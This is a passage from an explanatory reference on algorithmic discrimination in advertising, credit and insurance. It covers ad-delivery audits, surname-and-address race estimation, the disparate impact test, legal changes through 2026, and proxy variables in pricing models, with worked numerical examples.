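Suppose Daniel's lender bids $2 per click, and the platform predicts a 2 percent chance that Daniel will click and a 3 percent chance that his neighbor will. Ignoring ad quality, the lender's ad is worth 4 cents in Daniel's auction and 6 cents in the neighbor's. If the best rival ad is worth 5 cents in both, the neighbor sees the loan offer and Daniel does not. A small difference in predicted interest has determined who sees the offer, although neither the lender nor the platform intended to exclude anyone.

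In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) tested whether this happens on Facebook. They bought ads for 11 kinds of job, with five images for each, and ran them for 24 hours with the same audience and bidding strategy. Because all the ads faced the same competition, differences in who saw them had to come from their content.

Facebook reported the gender and location of an advertisement's viewers but not their race. The researchers therefore used North Carolina voter records to build an audience in which the white voters lived in one set of media markets and the Black voters in another. They could then infer a viewer's probable race from the viewer's location. For housing advertisements, they repeated the test with the markets swapped, so that regional tastes would not be mistaken for racial differences.

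In the most extreme cases, advertisements for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90 percent male and 72 percent white, advertisements for supermarket cashiers reached one that was 85 percent female, and advertisements for taxi drivers reached one that was 75 percent Black. Some housing advertisements reached an audience that was over 72 percent Black, while others reached one that was only 51 percent Black. The 51 percent figure was the unusual one, because a generic advertisement with no housing content reached an audience that was close to 72 percent Black.

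Two further experiments helped explain the skew. When the researchers raised one advertisement's daily budget from $1 to $50, the share of men in its audience fell from over 55 percent to under 45 percent. This fits the theory that other advertisers bid more for women's attention, so a low-budget campaign reaches mostly men. The researchers also made stereotypically masculine and feminine pictures almost transparent, so that people saw only a white square. Among all U.S. users, the masculine pictures still reached a much more male audience than the feminine ones, which suggests that software had classified the images before anyone could react to them.

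The study measured who saw a small set of advertisements, but did not track which viewers applied for a job or home. Meta, Facebook's owner, has since changed how it delivers housing, job and credit advertisements in the United States. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) evaluates that change.

European bodies have continued to object to how Meta shows job advertisements. In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Facebook showed "typically female professions" mainly to women (Dotto, 2025, *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*). According to the law firm Prakken d'Oliveira, the institute accepted an audit by the campaign group Global Witness as enough to create a presumption of discrimination. France's rights watchdog reached a similar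 conclusion that October, which Meta rejected (Reuters, 2025, *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*).

*Into the Unknown* (Corpus and Koenecke, 2026) examined how the objective chosen for an advertising campaign affects who sees it. The researchers worked with a state agency that advertised help for people starting businesses on Google and wanted to reach men and women equally. Two campaigns ran for 31 weeks with the same settings except for their objective. The one that maximized clicks reached an audience that was 55.0 percent male. The one that maximized *conversions*, meaning further clicks on useful parts of the agency's website, reached an audience that was 48.6 percent male. Men had been more likely to click on the advertisement, and women slightly more likely to go on to use the site. The researchers could not confirm that these tendencies caused the difference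 between the audiences, but they would lead an optimizer to produce it.

These percentages leave out users whose gender Google had not inferred. Earlier research suggests that these users are more likely to be poor or nonbinary, so an audit that covers only labeled users may miss some of the people most at risk of exclusion. The agency tried separate budgets for men and women, which reduced the male share in the click campaign to 52.2 percent but cost more per view and excluded everyone without a label. When the agency included unlabeled users, the male share was 54.7 percent, too close to the original share to be a clear improvement.

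Insurance advertising has received less attention in these audits. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025) lists a closed case alleging discrimination against women in how life insurance advertisements were displayed.

### Credit card offers with delayed costs

Vulnerable customers can also be the ones a firm most wants to reach. A credit card issuer may offer a low opening rate, called a *teaser rate*, and recover the money later through high interest and penalty fees. For example, a customer might borrow $1,000 on either of two hypothetical cards. The teaser card charges no interest for six months, then 18 percent a year, with a $35 late fee. The plain card charges 12 percent a year throughout, with a $15 late fee.

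| | Teaser card | Plain card |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's plan: repay after six months, never pay late | $0 | $60 |
| What happens: repay after a year, pay late three times | $195 | $165 |

A customer who trusts the plan will choose the teaser card and pay $30 more than the plain card would have cost, so the issuer profits from the customer's mistaken forecast.

In *Do credit card companies screen for behavioural biases?*, Ru and Schoar (2020) studied the offers that card issuers mailed to American households. A market research company paid more than 4,000 households a month for their credit card mail. The main analysis covers about 850,000 offers from 1999 to 2007. Ru and Schoar compared offers to households with different levels of education, after accounting for income, age, household composition, state and card issuer.

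Compared with people who had not finished high school, people with graduate degrees received offers with late fees 2 percent lower and fees for exceeding the credit limit 4 percent lower. They were 11 percent less likely to receive a teaser rate. Their annual fees, which a customer can easily see in advance, were 11.7 percent higher.

Only 6 percent of the offers mentioned late fees on the front page. If teaser rates simply suited people who are short of cash, issuers would have reason to display the later charges clearly. Offers to less educated households were even less likely to mention late fees on the front page, and used more difficult language on the back pages. These households also received more offers that were worse on all 14 measured terms than another offer sent to similar households that year. Late fees were higher for less educated households, but among equally educated people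 they were higher for richer households. Poverty alone therefore does not explain the pattern for education.

Issuers also responded to the risk of default, since a customer who misjudges the cost of a card is most profitable if they can still pay the bill. When a state sharply increased unemployment benefits, making residents better able to repay after losing a job, late fees in new offers rose by 2.7 percent and teaser rates became more common. This shift toward delayed charges was stronger for less educated households.

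The fee differences were small. Two percent of the average late fee was about 65 cents, so a customer who paid late every month would have owed less than $8 a year extra. The study had data on card offers but not on which cards people accepted or what they eventually paid. It is therefore better evidence that issuers adjusted their offers to customers' education than that this caused large losses. Hidden charges as a whole could cost customers much more than the differences between groups.

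### Equal approval rates, unequal access

A *funnel* counts how many potential customers remain at each stage of a sale. In this invented example, the west and east of a city each have 10,000 homeowners, with the same range of risks:

| Stage | West | East |
|---|---|---|
| Homeowners | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Reached by an advertisement or agent | 6,000 (60%) | 2,000 (20%) |
| Applied | 600 (10% of those reached) | 120 (6% of those reached) |
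| Accepted | 480 (80% of applicants) | 96 (80% of applicants) |
| Renewed after a year | 432 (90% of those accepted) | 72 (75% of those accepted) |

The insurer approves 80 percent of applicants in both districts. Yet after a year it insures six times as many homes in the west. Westerners are 3 times as likely to hear from the insurer, 1.67 times as likely to apply once they do, equally likely to be approved, and 1.2 times as likely to renew. Multiplying these ratios gives the factor of six.

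The overseer should start with the largest ratio, which here is the one for reach, and ask for advertising delivery reports and the locations of agents. Inquiry logs and paired tests could help explain the gap in applications. The gap in renewals might come from price increases, poor service or the insurer choosing to drop customers. The overseer should also record what each accepted customer bought, since American Family's repair cost coverage and replacement coverage would look the same in a count of policies.

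The insurer may be applying a stricter standard in the east even though the approval rates are equal. Suppose agents there discourage anyone whose house has an obvious defect, so that 114 of the 120 applicants meet the insurer's requirements. The insurer accepts only 96, so it has refused at least 18 qualified people. In the west, where agents encourage everyone to apply, only 480 of the 600 applicants may be qualified, and the insurer may have accepted all 480.

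An approval rate can also fall because access has improved. If the insurer starts advertising as widely in the east as in the west, it reaches 6,000 eastern homeowners, and 360 of them apply, the same 6 percent. Some of the new applicants have houses in worse condition, so the approval rate drops to 70 percent. The insurer now accepts 252 eastern homeowners instead of 96, but an overseer who looked only at approval rates would think it had become less fair.

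## Measuring a disparity and applying the disparate impact test

An overseer can compare two districts using addresses alone. A disparate impact claim compares people by a protected trait, such as race, that the firm may never have recorded. It also requires more than a difference between groups. Courts usually follow a three-step test like the one that HUD wrote into its housing regulations in 2013:

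1. The person who objects to a policy must show that it causes, or predictably will cause, greater harm to a protected group.
2. The firm must then show that the policy is necessary to achieve a substantial, legitimate and nondiscriminatory interest.
3. If the firm succeeds, the objector can still win by showing that another policy would serve the same interest with a less discriminatory effect.

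The disparate impact test comes from employment law. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled that an employer could not require a high school diploma or a passing score on a general aptitude test if the requirement shut out Black workers and did not measure their ability to do the job.

### Estimating race from a surname and an address

Mortgage lenders have to collect and report their applicants' race. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally forbids other consumer lenders from asking for it, and most insurers do not record it. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) points out that the law sometimes prohibits collecting racial information while requiring fair treatment across racial groups.

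Analysts therefore estimate race, most often with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG. The CFPB published an assessment of the method in 2014, when its fair lending staff were using it, and federal agencies relied on it in their settlement with the car lender Ally. BISG starts with the racial makeup of a person's neighborhood and adjusts it according to how common the person's surname is in each racial group. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) writes it as a form of Bayes' rule:

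P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(surname | race) × P(race | area)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The analyst multiplies the two terms for each race, then divides each product by the sum of the products so that the probabilities add up to 1. The figures for both terms come from the U.S. census.

Suppose Daniel, who wants a car loan, has a surname shared by 100 of every 100,000 white Americans, 400 of every 100,000 Black Americans and 10 of every 100,000 Hispanic Americans. For simplicity, suppose everyone in his neighborhood belongs to one of these groups.

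| Group | Share with Daniel's surname | Share of his neighborhood | Product | Daniel's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.10% | 70% | 0.070% | 46% |
| Black | 0.40% | 20% | 0.080% | 53% |
| Hispanic | 0.01% | 10% | 0.001% | 1% |

If Daniel moved to a neighborhood that was 90 percent white, 5 percent Black and 5 percent Hispanic, the estimated chance that he is Black would fall from 53 to 18 percent. This sensitivity to address causes systematic errors. *STRATA* (2025), which proposes a rival method, cites research by Argyle and Barber showing that BISG often classifies members of racial minorities in affluent neighborhoods as white. BISG's overall error rate on Florida voter records was 15.1 percent.

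Multiplying the two terms is valid only if surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race, but they often are related. Relatives who share a surname may live near each other, as *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) notes. In *A calibrated BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation*, Greengard and Gelman (2023) used state voter files to measure how surnames are distributed across places and adjusted the estimates accordingly. Another problem is that the census often undercounts minority groups, and its surname files leave out many of their less common names.

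### How mislabeling changes the measured gap

An analyst can turn these probabilities into labels, for example by classifying Daniel as Black because that is his most probable race. Some analysts assign a label only when the probability meets a threshold, such as 80 percent, and drop everyone else.

Suppose a lender approves 60 percent of 1,000 Black applicants and 80 percent of 1,000 white applicants, a true gap of 20 percentage points. The analyst's method labels 200 of the Black applicants white and 100 of the white applicants Black. If the mislabeled people are approved as often as others of their own race, the errors mix the two groups together and shrink the gap. Let a be the share of people labeled Black who are Black, and b the share of people labeled white who are white. Then:

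measured gap = (a + b − 1) × true gap

Here a is 800/900 and b is 900/1,100, so the measured gap is about 0.71 × 20, or 14 points.

But the labeling errors may be related to approval. Suppose the 200 Black applicants labeled white live in affluent areas, and the lender approves 80 percent of them. The 100 white applicants labeled Black live in poor areas, and the lender approves 60 percent of them. The approval rates for all Black and all white applicants are the same as before.

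| | Errors unrelated to approval | Errors related to approval |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate of people labeled Black | 62% | 56% |
| Approval rate of people labeled white | 76% | 82% |
| Measured gap | 14 points | 26 points |
| True gap | 20 points | 20 points |

The method labels 85 percent of applicants correctly in both cases, which is about as accurate as BISG was on the Florida records, so an overseer cannot tell from accuracy alone whether the measured gap is too large or too small. A general formula in *ℓBISG* (2026) shows that the direction of the error depends on how often the lender approves the mislabeled people in each group. The lender cannot find those approval rates without knowing the applicants' true race. *STRATA* reports that Greenwald and colleagues found such errors distorted measured approval gaps in small-business lending by up to 43 percent.

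Another approach, *weighting*, counts each applicant partly toward each race instead of assigning one label. Daniel would count as 0.53 of a Black applicant and 0.46 of a white one. This discards less information than labeling but can hide a real gap. Suppose two applicants have the same surname and live on the same street, so each is given a 50 percent chance of being Black. The lender refuses the Black applicant and approves the white one. Weighting assigns half of each decision to each race, so this pair shows no gap.

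*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) compared the two approaches on mortgage applications with known applicant race. Labeling by threshold generally overstated the gap, by an amount that varied strongly with the threshold, while weighting tended to understate it. Under realistic assumptions, neither estimate converges to the true gap as more applications are collected, according to *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025).

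A newer family of models, called BIRDiE, compares people in the same place who have different surnames. In a simplified example, one neighborhood has two equally large groups of applicants. The surnames in the first group imply that 80 percent of its members are Black and the rest white, and the lender approves 64 percent of them. In the second group 20 percent are Black, and the lender approves 76 percent. If B and W are the approval rates of Black and white applicants:

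0.8B + 0.2W = 64
0.2B + 0.8W = 76

The solution is B = 60 and W = 80, a gap of 20 points. Weighting the same data would give a gap of 7 points. BIRDiE assumes that surname is unrelated to approval among people of the same race in the same place who are alike in the other recorded ways. That would be false if a loan officer mistreated white applicants whose surnames sounded Black, or if some surnames were more common in rich families.

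### Two measures of disparity

For decisions such as loan approvals, analysts often use the *adverse impact ratio*, which is the approval rate of the protected group divided by that of the comparison group. For the lender above, it is 60/80, or 0.75. Under federal employment guidelines, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. Analysts have borrowed this "four-fifths rule" for lending, though it is not a legal limit there. The mislabeled data would give a ratio of either 0.81 or 0.68, so the labeling errors could determine whether the lender's ratio falls below 0.8.

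The ratio also depends on whether the analyst counts approvals or refusals. A lender that approves 98 percent of Black applicants and 99 percent of white applicants has an adverse impact ratio of 0.99, yet it refuses Black applicants twice as often.

A low ratio can also arise by chance when the sample is small. If a branch approves 6 of 10 Black applicants and 16 of 20 white ones, the ratio is again 0.75. But if the branch had chosen 22 of the 30 applicants at random, a gap at least that large in favor of the white applicants would occur about 23 percent of the time.

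For prices, an analyst can use the *risk-adjusted price gap*, the difference in average price that remains after accounting for differences in expected cost. The home insurer in the first section of this reference charged Black customers an average of $1,180 and white customers $980. Their expected costs averaged $1,130 and $930, so the risk-adjusted gap was zero. Now suppose the insurer adds $100 to the bill of anyone its retention model expects to stay, which describes 60 percent of its Black customers and 40 percent of its white ones:

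| | Black customers | White customers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average price | $1,240 | $1,020 | $220 |
| Average expected cost | $1,130 | $930 | $200 |
| Price minus expected cost | $110 | $90 | $20 |

The risk-adjusted gap is $20. Subtraction works here because the insurer raises the price by one dollar for each extra dollar of cost. When an insurer does not price this way, analysts usually estimate the gap with a regression, a statistical model that compares the prices of customers with similar costs. Using estimated race can bias this result too, because errors in BISG are often related to the other variables in the regression.

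The measure detects racial differences in margins, but it takes the insurer's cost estimates as given. It would not show, for example, that the insurer could have inspected roofs instead of pricing by district. An analyst can also hide a gap by adjusting for too much. If the retention model relies mainly on district, a regression that includes district will attribute most of the $20 to geography.

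### One underwriting rule, step by step

A mortgage lender refuses anyone who earns less than $60,000 a year. It receives 1,000 applications from white people and 500 from Black people, and it knows their race. The table shows how many applicants meet its other requirements, how many of those also meet the income rule, and how many the lender would approve under a different rule.

| | White applicants | Black applicants | Adverse impact ratio |
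|---|---|---|---|
| Meet all other requirements | 900 (90%) | 400 (80%) | 0.89 |
| Also meet the income rule | 810 (81%) | 280 (56%) | 0.69 |
| Approved under a payment limit instead | 780 (78%) | 320 (64%) | 0.82 |

The first step is to show that the policy causes a disparity. The lender's approval rates differ by 25 percentage points but would differ by only 10 without the income rule, so the rule accounts for 15 points. To challenge the other 10, an objector would have to identify the requirement that causes them.

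The Supreme Court stressed this link in *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), which allowed disparate impact claims in housing. A Dallas nonprofit had sued the state agency that awards tax credits for affordable housing. Excluding housing for the elderly, the agency had approved credits for 49.7 percent of the units proposed in areas that were less than 10 percent white, but for only 37.4 percent in areas that were at least 90 percent white. The nonprofit argued that this kept low-income housing out of white suburbs.

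The vote was five to four. The Court also said that a claim based on a statistical disparity fails unless the plaintiff identifies a policy that causes the disparity. It called this a "robust causality requirement" and wanted it to keep firms and agencies from adopting racial quotas merely to avoid being sued. The case then returned to the trial court, where the judge dismissed it in 2016. The judge ruled that the nonprofit's objection to how the agency used its discretion did not identify a specific policy.

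A written income rule is much easier to challenge because an objector can remove it from the calculation and see what changes, as in the table.

**The second step is business justification.** In the lender's older records, 6 percent of borrowers who earned less than $60,000 defaulted, compared with 3 percent of those who earned more. Avoiding default is a legitimate interest, and the records link default to income. The objector might reply that the $60,000 cutoff is arbitrary if borrowers who earn $55,000 default no more often than those who earn $65,000.

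The lender may have another reason. People with low incomes usually take small loans, which cost almost as much to service as large ones but earn less interest. These applicants would be low-value customers even if they never missed a payment. If the lender relies on this reason, the objector at step three must look for another way to cover the cost of small loans, such as a minimum fee. American Family did something similar in Milwaukee when it replaced its minimum home value with a minimum premium.

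The third step is to look for a less discriminatory alternative. Suppose the lender wants to limit defaults. The objector proposes dropping the income rule and refusing loans whose monthly payment would exceed a third of the applicant's income. Someone earning $50,000 could then get a small mortgage, but a very large one would be refused even to someone earning $70,000. The lender would make 1,100 loans instead of 1,090 and, based on its records, would expect about 33 defaults under either rule. The gap in approval rates would fall from 25 points to 14, so on these figures the income rule fails the test.

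The result might depend on who has to prove that the alternative would work. Under HUD's regulation, the objector must prove this, but usually lacks the lender's records and has to obtain them through the lawsuit. An objector who cannot test the payment limit on past loans may lose even if the limit would have worked. Computer searches for alternatives have made this step more practical, at least for people with access to the data.

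### Why insurance is harder

American insurance law requires prices to reflect expected costs. An insurer accused of overcharging a protected group can therefore argue, at step two of the disparate impact test, that it charged according to risk because state law required it to.

An objector would then have to find a rating factor, or set of factors, that predicts claims about as well with a smaller disparity. In a 2007 study of car insurance, the Federal Trade Commission tried and failed to build a credit-based insurance score that still predicted risk effectively while narrowing the differences between racial and ethnic groups.

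The defense does not cover every part of a price. The $100 loyalty surcharge in the example above is unrelated to expected claims, so the insurer could not justify the resulting $20 gap as risk-based pricing and would need some other business reason. The defense is also weaker for marketing, customer service and claims handling.

The McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, which leaves insurance regulation mainly to the states, also protects insurers. Unless a federal law specifically concerns insurance, courts may not apply it where doing so would "invalidate, impair, or supersede" a state's insurance law. The Fair Housing Act does not specifically concern insurance, so the outcome of a disparate impact claim against an insurer depends on what the state allows.

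Patrick Ojo, a Black homeowner, sued Farmers, alleging that its credit scoring raised premiums for minority customers in Texas. The federal appeals court asked the Texas Supreme Court what state law allowed, and it answered in 2011 that insurers could use race-neutral credit scoring even if it had a racially disparate impact. A federal ban would have conflicted with that law, so Ojo lost. A homeowner could bring the same claim in a state that forbids unjustified disparities, because the federal and state rules would not conflict.

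Insurance trade associations also challenged HUD's regulation in court. Two of them sued in Washington in 2013 and won the next year, when a judge ruled that the Fair Housing Act covers only intentional discrimination. The Supreme Court rejected that reading in *Inclusive Communities*. The case went back to the same judge, who upheld the regulation in September 2023. A third association sued in Chicago, where a judge ordered HUD in 2014 to respond more fully to the insurers' objections. In its 2016 response, HUD refused to exempt insurance as a whole and left disputes over the McCarran-Ferguson Act to individual cases. The Chicago court ruled for HUD in March 2024. If HUD now deletes the regulation, the associations will have nothing left to challenge, but homeowners will still be able to sue insurers under the Act itself.

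*Huskey v. State Farm*, filed in Illinois in December 2022, concerns claims handling. Jacqueline Huskey, a Black homeowner, alleges that State Farm's automated fraud screening subjects Black customers' claims to more suspicion and delay. Her lawyers relied on a survey of about 800 homeowners, in which Black customers were more likely to report having to submit extra paperwork.

In September 2023, a judge dismissed some of Huskey's claims but let the main disparate impact claim continue. The judge found that the complaint plausibly linked the disparity to State Farm's algorithms, although Huskey could not yet say exactly how they worked. The judge did not decide whether her allegations were true. The survey could show that Black and white customers had different experiences, but establishing the cause would probably require the company's records of which claims its software flagged and why.

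### The law in late 2026

The federal government is now withdrawing from disparate impact enforcement. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to eliminate this form of liability "to the maximum degree possible" in Executive Order 14281. Three banking regulators then announced changes to their supervision, according to Hinshaw's *The CFPB's Proposed Disparate Impact Amendments to Regulation B*. In August 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said it would no longer bring disparate impact claims in any context. But neither an agency nor the president can repeal a law passed by Congress, as American Banker's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* points out.

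**Housing.** HUD has repeatedly changed its disparate impact regulation. Its 2020 version, written during Trump's first term, tried to incorporate the limits from *Inclusive Communities*. A federal court in Massachusetts blocked that version before it took effect, and HUD restored the 2013 version in 2023. In January 2026, HUD proposed deleting the regulation. It argued that case law keeps developing, so a fixed regulation goes out of date, and that the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright* ended courts' obligation to defer to an agency's reading of a statute.

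HUD's supplemental notice in August proposed to remove similar provisions from its rules for organizations that receive federal housing money. The new comment period ran until October 9 (Williams, 2026, *HUD Proposes to Eliminate Agency's Title VI Disparate Impact Regulations*), and the deletion was still a proposal that autumn. Georgetown Law's *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* argues that if the deletion becomes final, disparate impact claims may become harder to bring because courts will have to settle more of the details.

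**Credit.** On April 22, 2026, the CFPB issued a rule removing the "effects test" from Regulation B, effective July 21. The old official commentary said the Equal Credit Opportunity Act might prohibit a practice with a disproportionately negative effect unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably achieve as well by less harmful means. The new text states that the Act does not provide for such a test.

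The legal dispute is over the wording of two statutes. The Fair Housing Act forbids certain actions that "otherwise make unavailable" a home, which refers to results. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination "on the basis of" protected traits, which the bureau reads as referring to intent. The National Consumer Law Center disagrees. In *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, it argues that Congress modeled the credit statute on the approach in *Griggs* and has since amended it several times without rejecting the effects test.

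Appeals courts have not settled whether borrowers can bring disparate impact claims. According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, the Sixth Circuit has assumed that they can, the D.C. Circuit has declined to decide, and earlier Ninth Circuit decisions allowed courts to consider the effects of a lender's practices. A borrower can still sue and ask a court to reject the CFPB's reading.

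The rule preserves the ban on intentional discrimination. For example, a lender may not choose a neutral criterion because it will exclude Black applicants. The bureau has indicated that lenders may keep estimating applicants' race to monitor their own results, and Husch Blackwell advises them to do so because other laws still apply.

In its May suit, the National Fair Housing Alliance challenges both the bureau's reading of the statute and the process behind the rule. According to NCLC, the Alliance argues that the bureau allowed only 32 days for comments, analyzed costs and benefits inadequately, skipped a required consultation on small businesses, and acted under a director who lacked authority. The Alliance did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case proceeds. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development groups filed the second suit on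 October 29, three months after the rule took effect.

**States.** New Jersey's Division on Civil Rights adopted a detailed disparate impact rule on December 15, 2025. It covers housing and home lending as well as employment, public accommodations and contracting. The Mortgage Bankers Association, which represents more than 2,000 companies, sued on September 3, 2026 to block it. Romero (2026), in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, describes the association's account of how the rule departs from federal law:

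| Issue | Federal approach | New Jersey's rule, according to the association |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of a disparity | A gap caused by the lender's own policy | Broad national, state or census figures can be enough |
| Size of the gap | Courts usually look for a meaningful difference | The gap need not be large or statistically significant |
| Less discriminatory alternative | The objector must prove that one exists | The lender must prove that none exists |

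Because of the last difference, the lender in the income rule example would have to search for alternatives itself in New Jersey, and could lose if it had never tested a payment limit. That puts the work on the party that holds the records, but proving that no better rule exists is harder than proving that a particular one does. The association argues that New Jersey's rule violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection and conflicts with federal law. Romero reported on the suit the day after the association filed it, when no judge had ruled on these claims.

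An Illinois law signed on July 31, 2026 extends disparate impact liability to loans and credit cards from January 1, 2027, according to Orrick's *Illinois expands state disparate-impact liability to lending and credit decisions* (2026). A practice with a disparate impact will be unlawful if it is not necessary to achieve a substantial, legitimate interest, or if a less discriminatory practice could serve that interest. In September, fourteen state attorneys general announced that they would keep enforcing federal and state civil rights protections in housing and lending (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). If Daniel's lender refuses him under a neutral rule that harms Black applicants, his best chance of challenging the refusal may now depend on which state he lives in.

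### Unjustified harm or racial balancing?

Supporters of the test say it identifies discrimination that nobody admits to and harm that nobody intended. The California Civil Rights Department (2026) called it a key tool against "insidious discrimination" when it opposed HUD's proposal. An insurer that dislikes Black neighborhoods can refuse to cover old, cheap houses and never mention race. The test lets a court examine that rule without proof of what the managers were thinking. It also applies to a lender that adopted a minimum income requirement years ago out of habit and has never checked whether something else would work better.

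The test also has supporters outside civil rights groups. The National Association of Realtors (NAR, 2026) told HUD that disparate impact liability in housing is settled law and that it helps protect property rights against discriminatory local government policies.

Critics, including the FTC, object that almost every policy affects groups differently. The FTC adds that the test requires officials to analyze outcomes by race, which it considers contrary to constitutional values. HUD argues that firms will try to avoid liability by adjusting their decisions until the racial figures look acceptable, and so treat some people worse because of their race. The Mortgage Bankers Association says New Jersey's rule leaves lenders in this position, citing a provision under which an interest in diversity, or in wider access for an underserved group, can by itself justify a challenged practice.

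The second and third steps are meant to prevent this. A lender may keep a rule that predicts default well and has no equally good substitute, no matter how large the disparity. But the lender learns whether a court agrees only after paying for a defense. If the rule saves $200,000 a year and a lawsuit would cost $2 million, dropping the rule or quietly relaxing it for some applicants may look cheaper, even though relaxing it by race would be illegal. HUD bases its case on this incentive and on constitutional law, and its notice gives no figures on how often lenders have responded this way.

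The two sides also mean different things by a race-conscious decision. If the mortgage lender replaced its income rule with the payment limit, it would judge every applicant by the same formula, without looking at race, but it would have chosen that formula partly because of its effect on Black applicants. It would approve 40 more Black applicants and 30 fewer white applicants, with the same number of expected defaults. Supporters would say the change removes an unnecessary barrier. A critic could answer that some white applicants would be denied loans because of a choice made with race in mind, though a lender that cared only about default would have had no reason to prefer the old rule.

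Adding points to Black applicants' credit scores would be different, because two people with identical finances could get different credit decisions. The credit statute forbids that as disparate treatment. New Jersey's provision on diversity is therefore more open to the critics' objection than the ordinary third step, which requires only a policy that serves the firm's existing interest with less harm.

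Errors in measuring race can make a disparity look larger or smaller than it is, which gives both sides reason for caution. If the true gap is 20 points, a car lender that relies on BISG might see 26 and abandon a sound rule to correct a difference that is partly an error. It might also see 14 and conclude that it has no problem. Lenders that know their applicants' race can check how much BISG would distort the gap, as Chen and colleagues did with mortgages, but a car lender has no such records.

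## Removing a variable from the model

The simplest specification remedy is to forbid an input. For example, a regulator orders insurers not to use sex, and they delete it from their pricing models. Customers can easily understand such a rule, and an examiner can start checking compliance by reading the application form. But the permitted variables may carry information about sex, in which case they gain weight in the model once sex is removed.

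### How other variables take its place

Suppose a car insurer has 1,000 male and 1,000 female customers. A woman with an ordinary car costs the insurer $400 a year on average. A powerful car adds $100 to the expected cost, and being male adds $200. Seventy percent of the men and 30 percent of the women drive powerful cars.

After a ban on using sex, the insurer estimates costs from the car alone. Its 1,000 customers with powerful cars include 700 men and cost $640 each on average. Its 1,000 customers with ordinary cars include 300 men and cost $460 each on average. If we leave out expenses and profit, the insurer now charges $180 more for a powerful car, although the car itself adds only $100 to the cost. The other $80 is there because most customers with powerful cars are men. The car has become a *proxy*, a permitted variable that carries information about a forbidden one.

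The same thing can happen in any linear regression. Let x be the permitted variable and d the forbidden one:

cost = a + bx + cd + error

If the two variables are related, x also predicts d:

d = m + kx + remainder

Substituting the second equation into the first gives:

cost = (a + cm) + (b + ck)x + new error

A model without d therefore estimates the effect of x as b + ck instead of b. In the example, b is $100 and c is $200. The value of k is 0.4, because men make up 70 percent of the people with powerful cars and 30 percent of the rest. Economists call the extra ck *omitted-variable bias*.

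The bias disappears only if c or k is zero, meaning that sex has no effect on cost once the insurer knows the car, or that men and women choose the same cars. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) gives a general version of the first condition, which is that dropping a trait is harmless if claims are independent of it among people who are alike in the other inputs.

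A real model may have dozens of inputs, which together could identify a customer's sex almost perfectly. Removing sex from the model would then barely change any price. Prince and Schwarcz (2023) expect proxies to become a greater problem as AI improves and firms collect more data. Actuaries call the price from a model without the forbidden variable an *unawareness price*, and *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (2022) concludes that it still discriminates indirectly.

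### Estimating with the variable, predicting without it

*Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* (Pope and Sydnor, 2011) proposed a way to eliminate the proxy effect. The analyst first fits the model with the forbidden variable included, so that the other coefficients do not absorb its effect, and then sets prices as if everyone had the average value of that variable. Half of the insurer's customers are men, so each customer pays $400 plus half of $200, and those with a powerful car pay another $100.

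| Method | Woman, ordinary car | Man, ordinary car | Woman, powerful car | Man, powerful car | Men's average minus women's | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use sex and car | $400 | $600 | $500 | $700 | $240 | $0 |
| Remove sex | $460 | $460 | $640 | $640 | $72 | $92 |
| Hold sex at its average | $500 | $500 | $600 | $600 | $40 | $100 |
| Remove sex and car | $550 | $550 | $550 | $550 | $0 | $128 |

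The typical error is the root-mean-square difference between a customer's price and expected cost. All four methods collect the same total. Holding sex at its average raises the typical error from $92 to $100, because the insurer no longer uses the car to infer the driver's sex. Removing the car as well would raise it to $128. Pope and Sydnor, who used data from an American system for profiling unemployed workers, also found that their method kept more accuracy than banning contentious variables.

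Men still pay $40 more on average, because more of them own powerful cars, which cost more to insure no matter who drives them. The method removes the proxy effect but not this difference.

Actuaries have extended the idea to nonlinear models. The unawareness price for a powerful car is 0.7 × $700 + 0.3 × $500, or $640, where the weights 0.7 and 0.3 are the shares of men and women among people with such cars. *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022) describes the *discrimination-free price*, which uses the same weights for every car. Rival corrections can produce quite different prices. *Discrimination-insensitive pricing* (2026) gives an example in which one of them results in a higher price for the riskiest customers than the most accurate model would set for a man.

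Regulators rarely require any of these methods. An insurer that has never recorded race cannot include it in a model, and estimating race from surnames and addresses introduces errors. According to IZA World of Labor (2021), states complying with privacy laws such as Europe's General Data Protection Regulation have also made it unlawful to put gender, age or ethnicity in a statistical model. Prince and Schwarcz suggest that the law could instead require firms to collect such data and to use models that isolate the predictive power of the permitted variables.

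Compliance is also harder to check. An examiner can see whether a form asks for a customer's sex, but would have to refit the model to find out whether the surcharge for a powerful car should be $100 or $180.

### Europe's ban on pricing by sex

A 2004 European directive required equal treatment of men and women in the sale of goods and services, but it let member states exempt insurance prices. The Belgian consumer association Test-Achats and two individuals challenged Belgium's use of the exemption for life insurance. On March 1, 2011, the European Court of Justice ruled that the exemption was incompatible with equal treatment. The exemption became invalid on December 21, 2012, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

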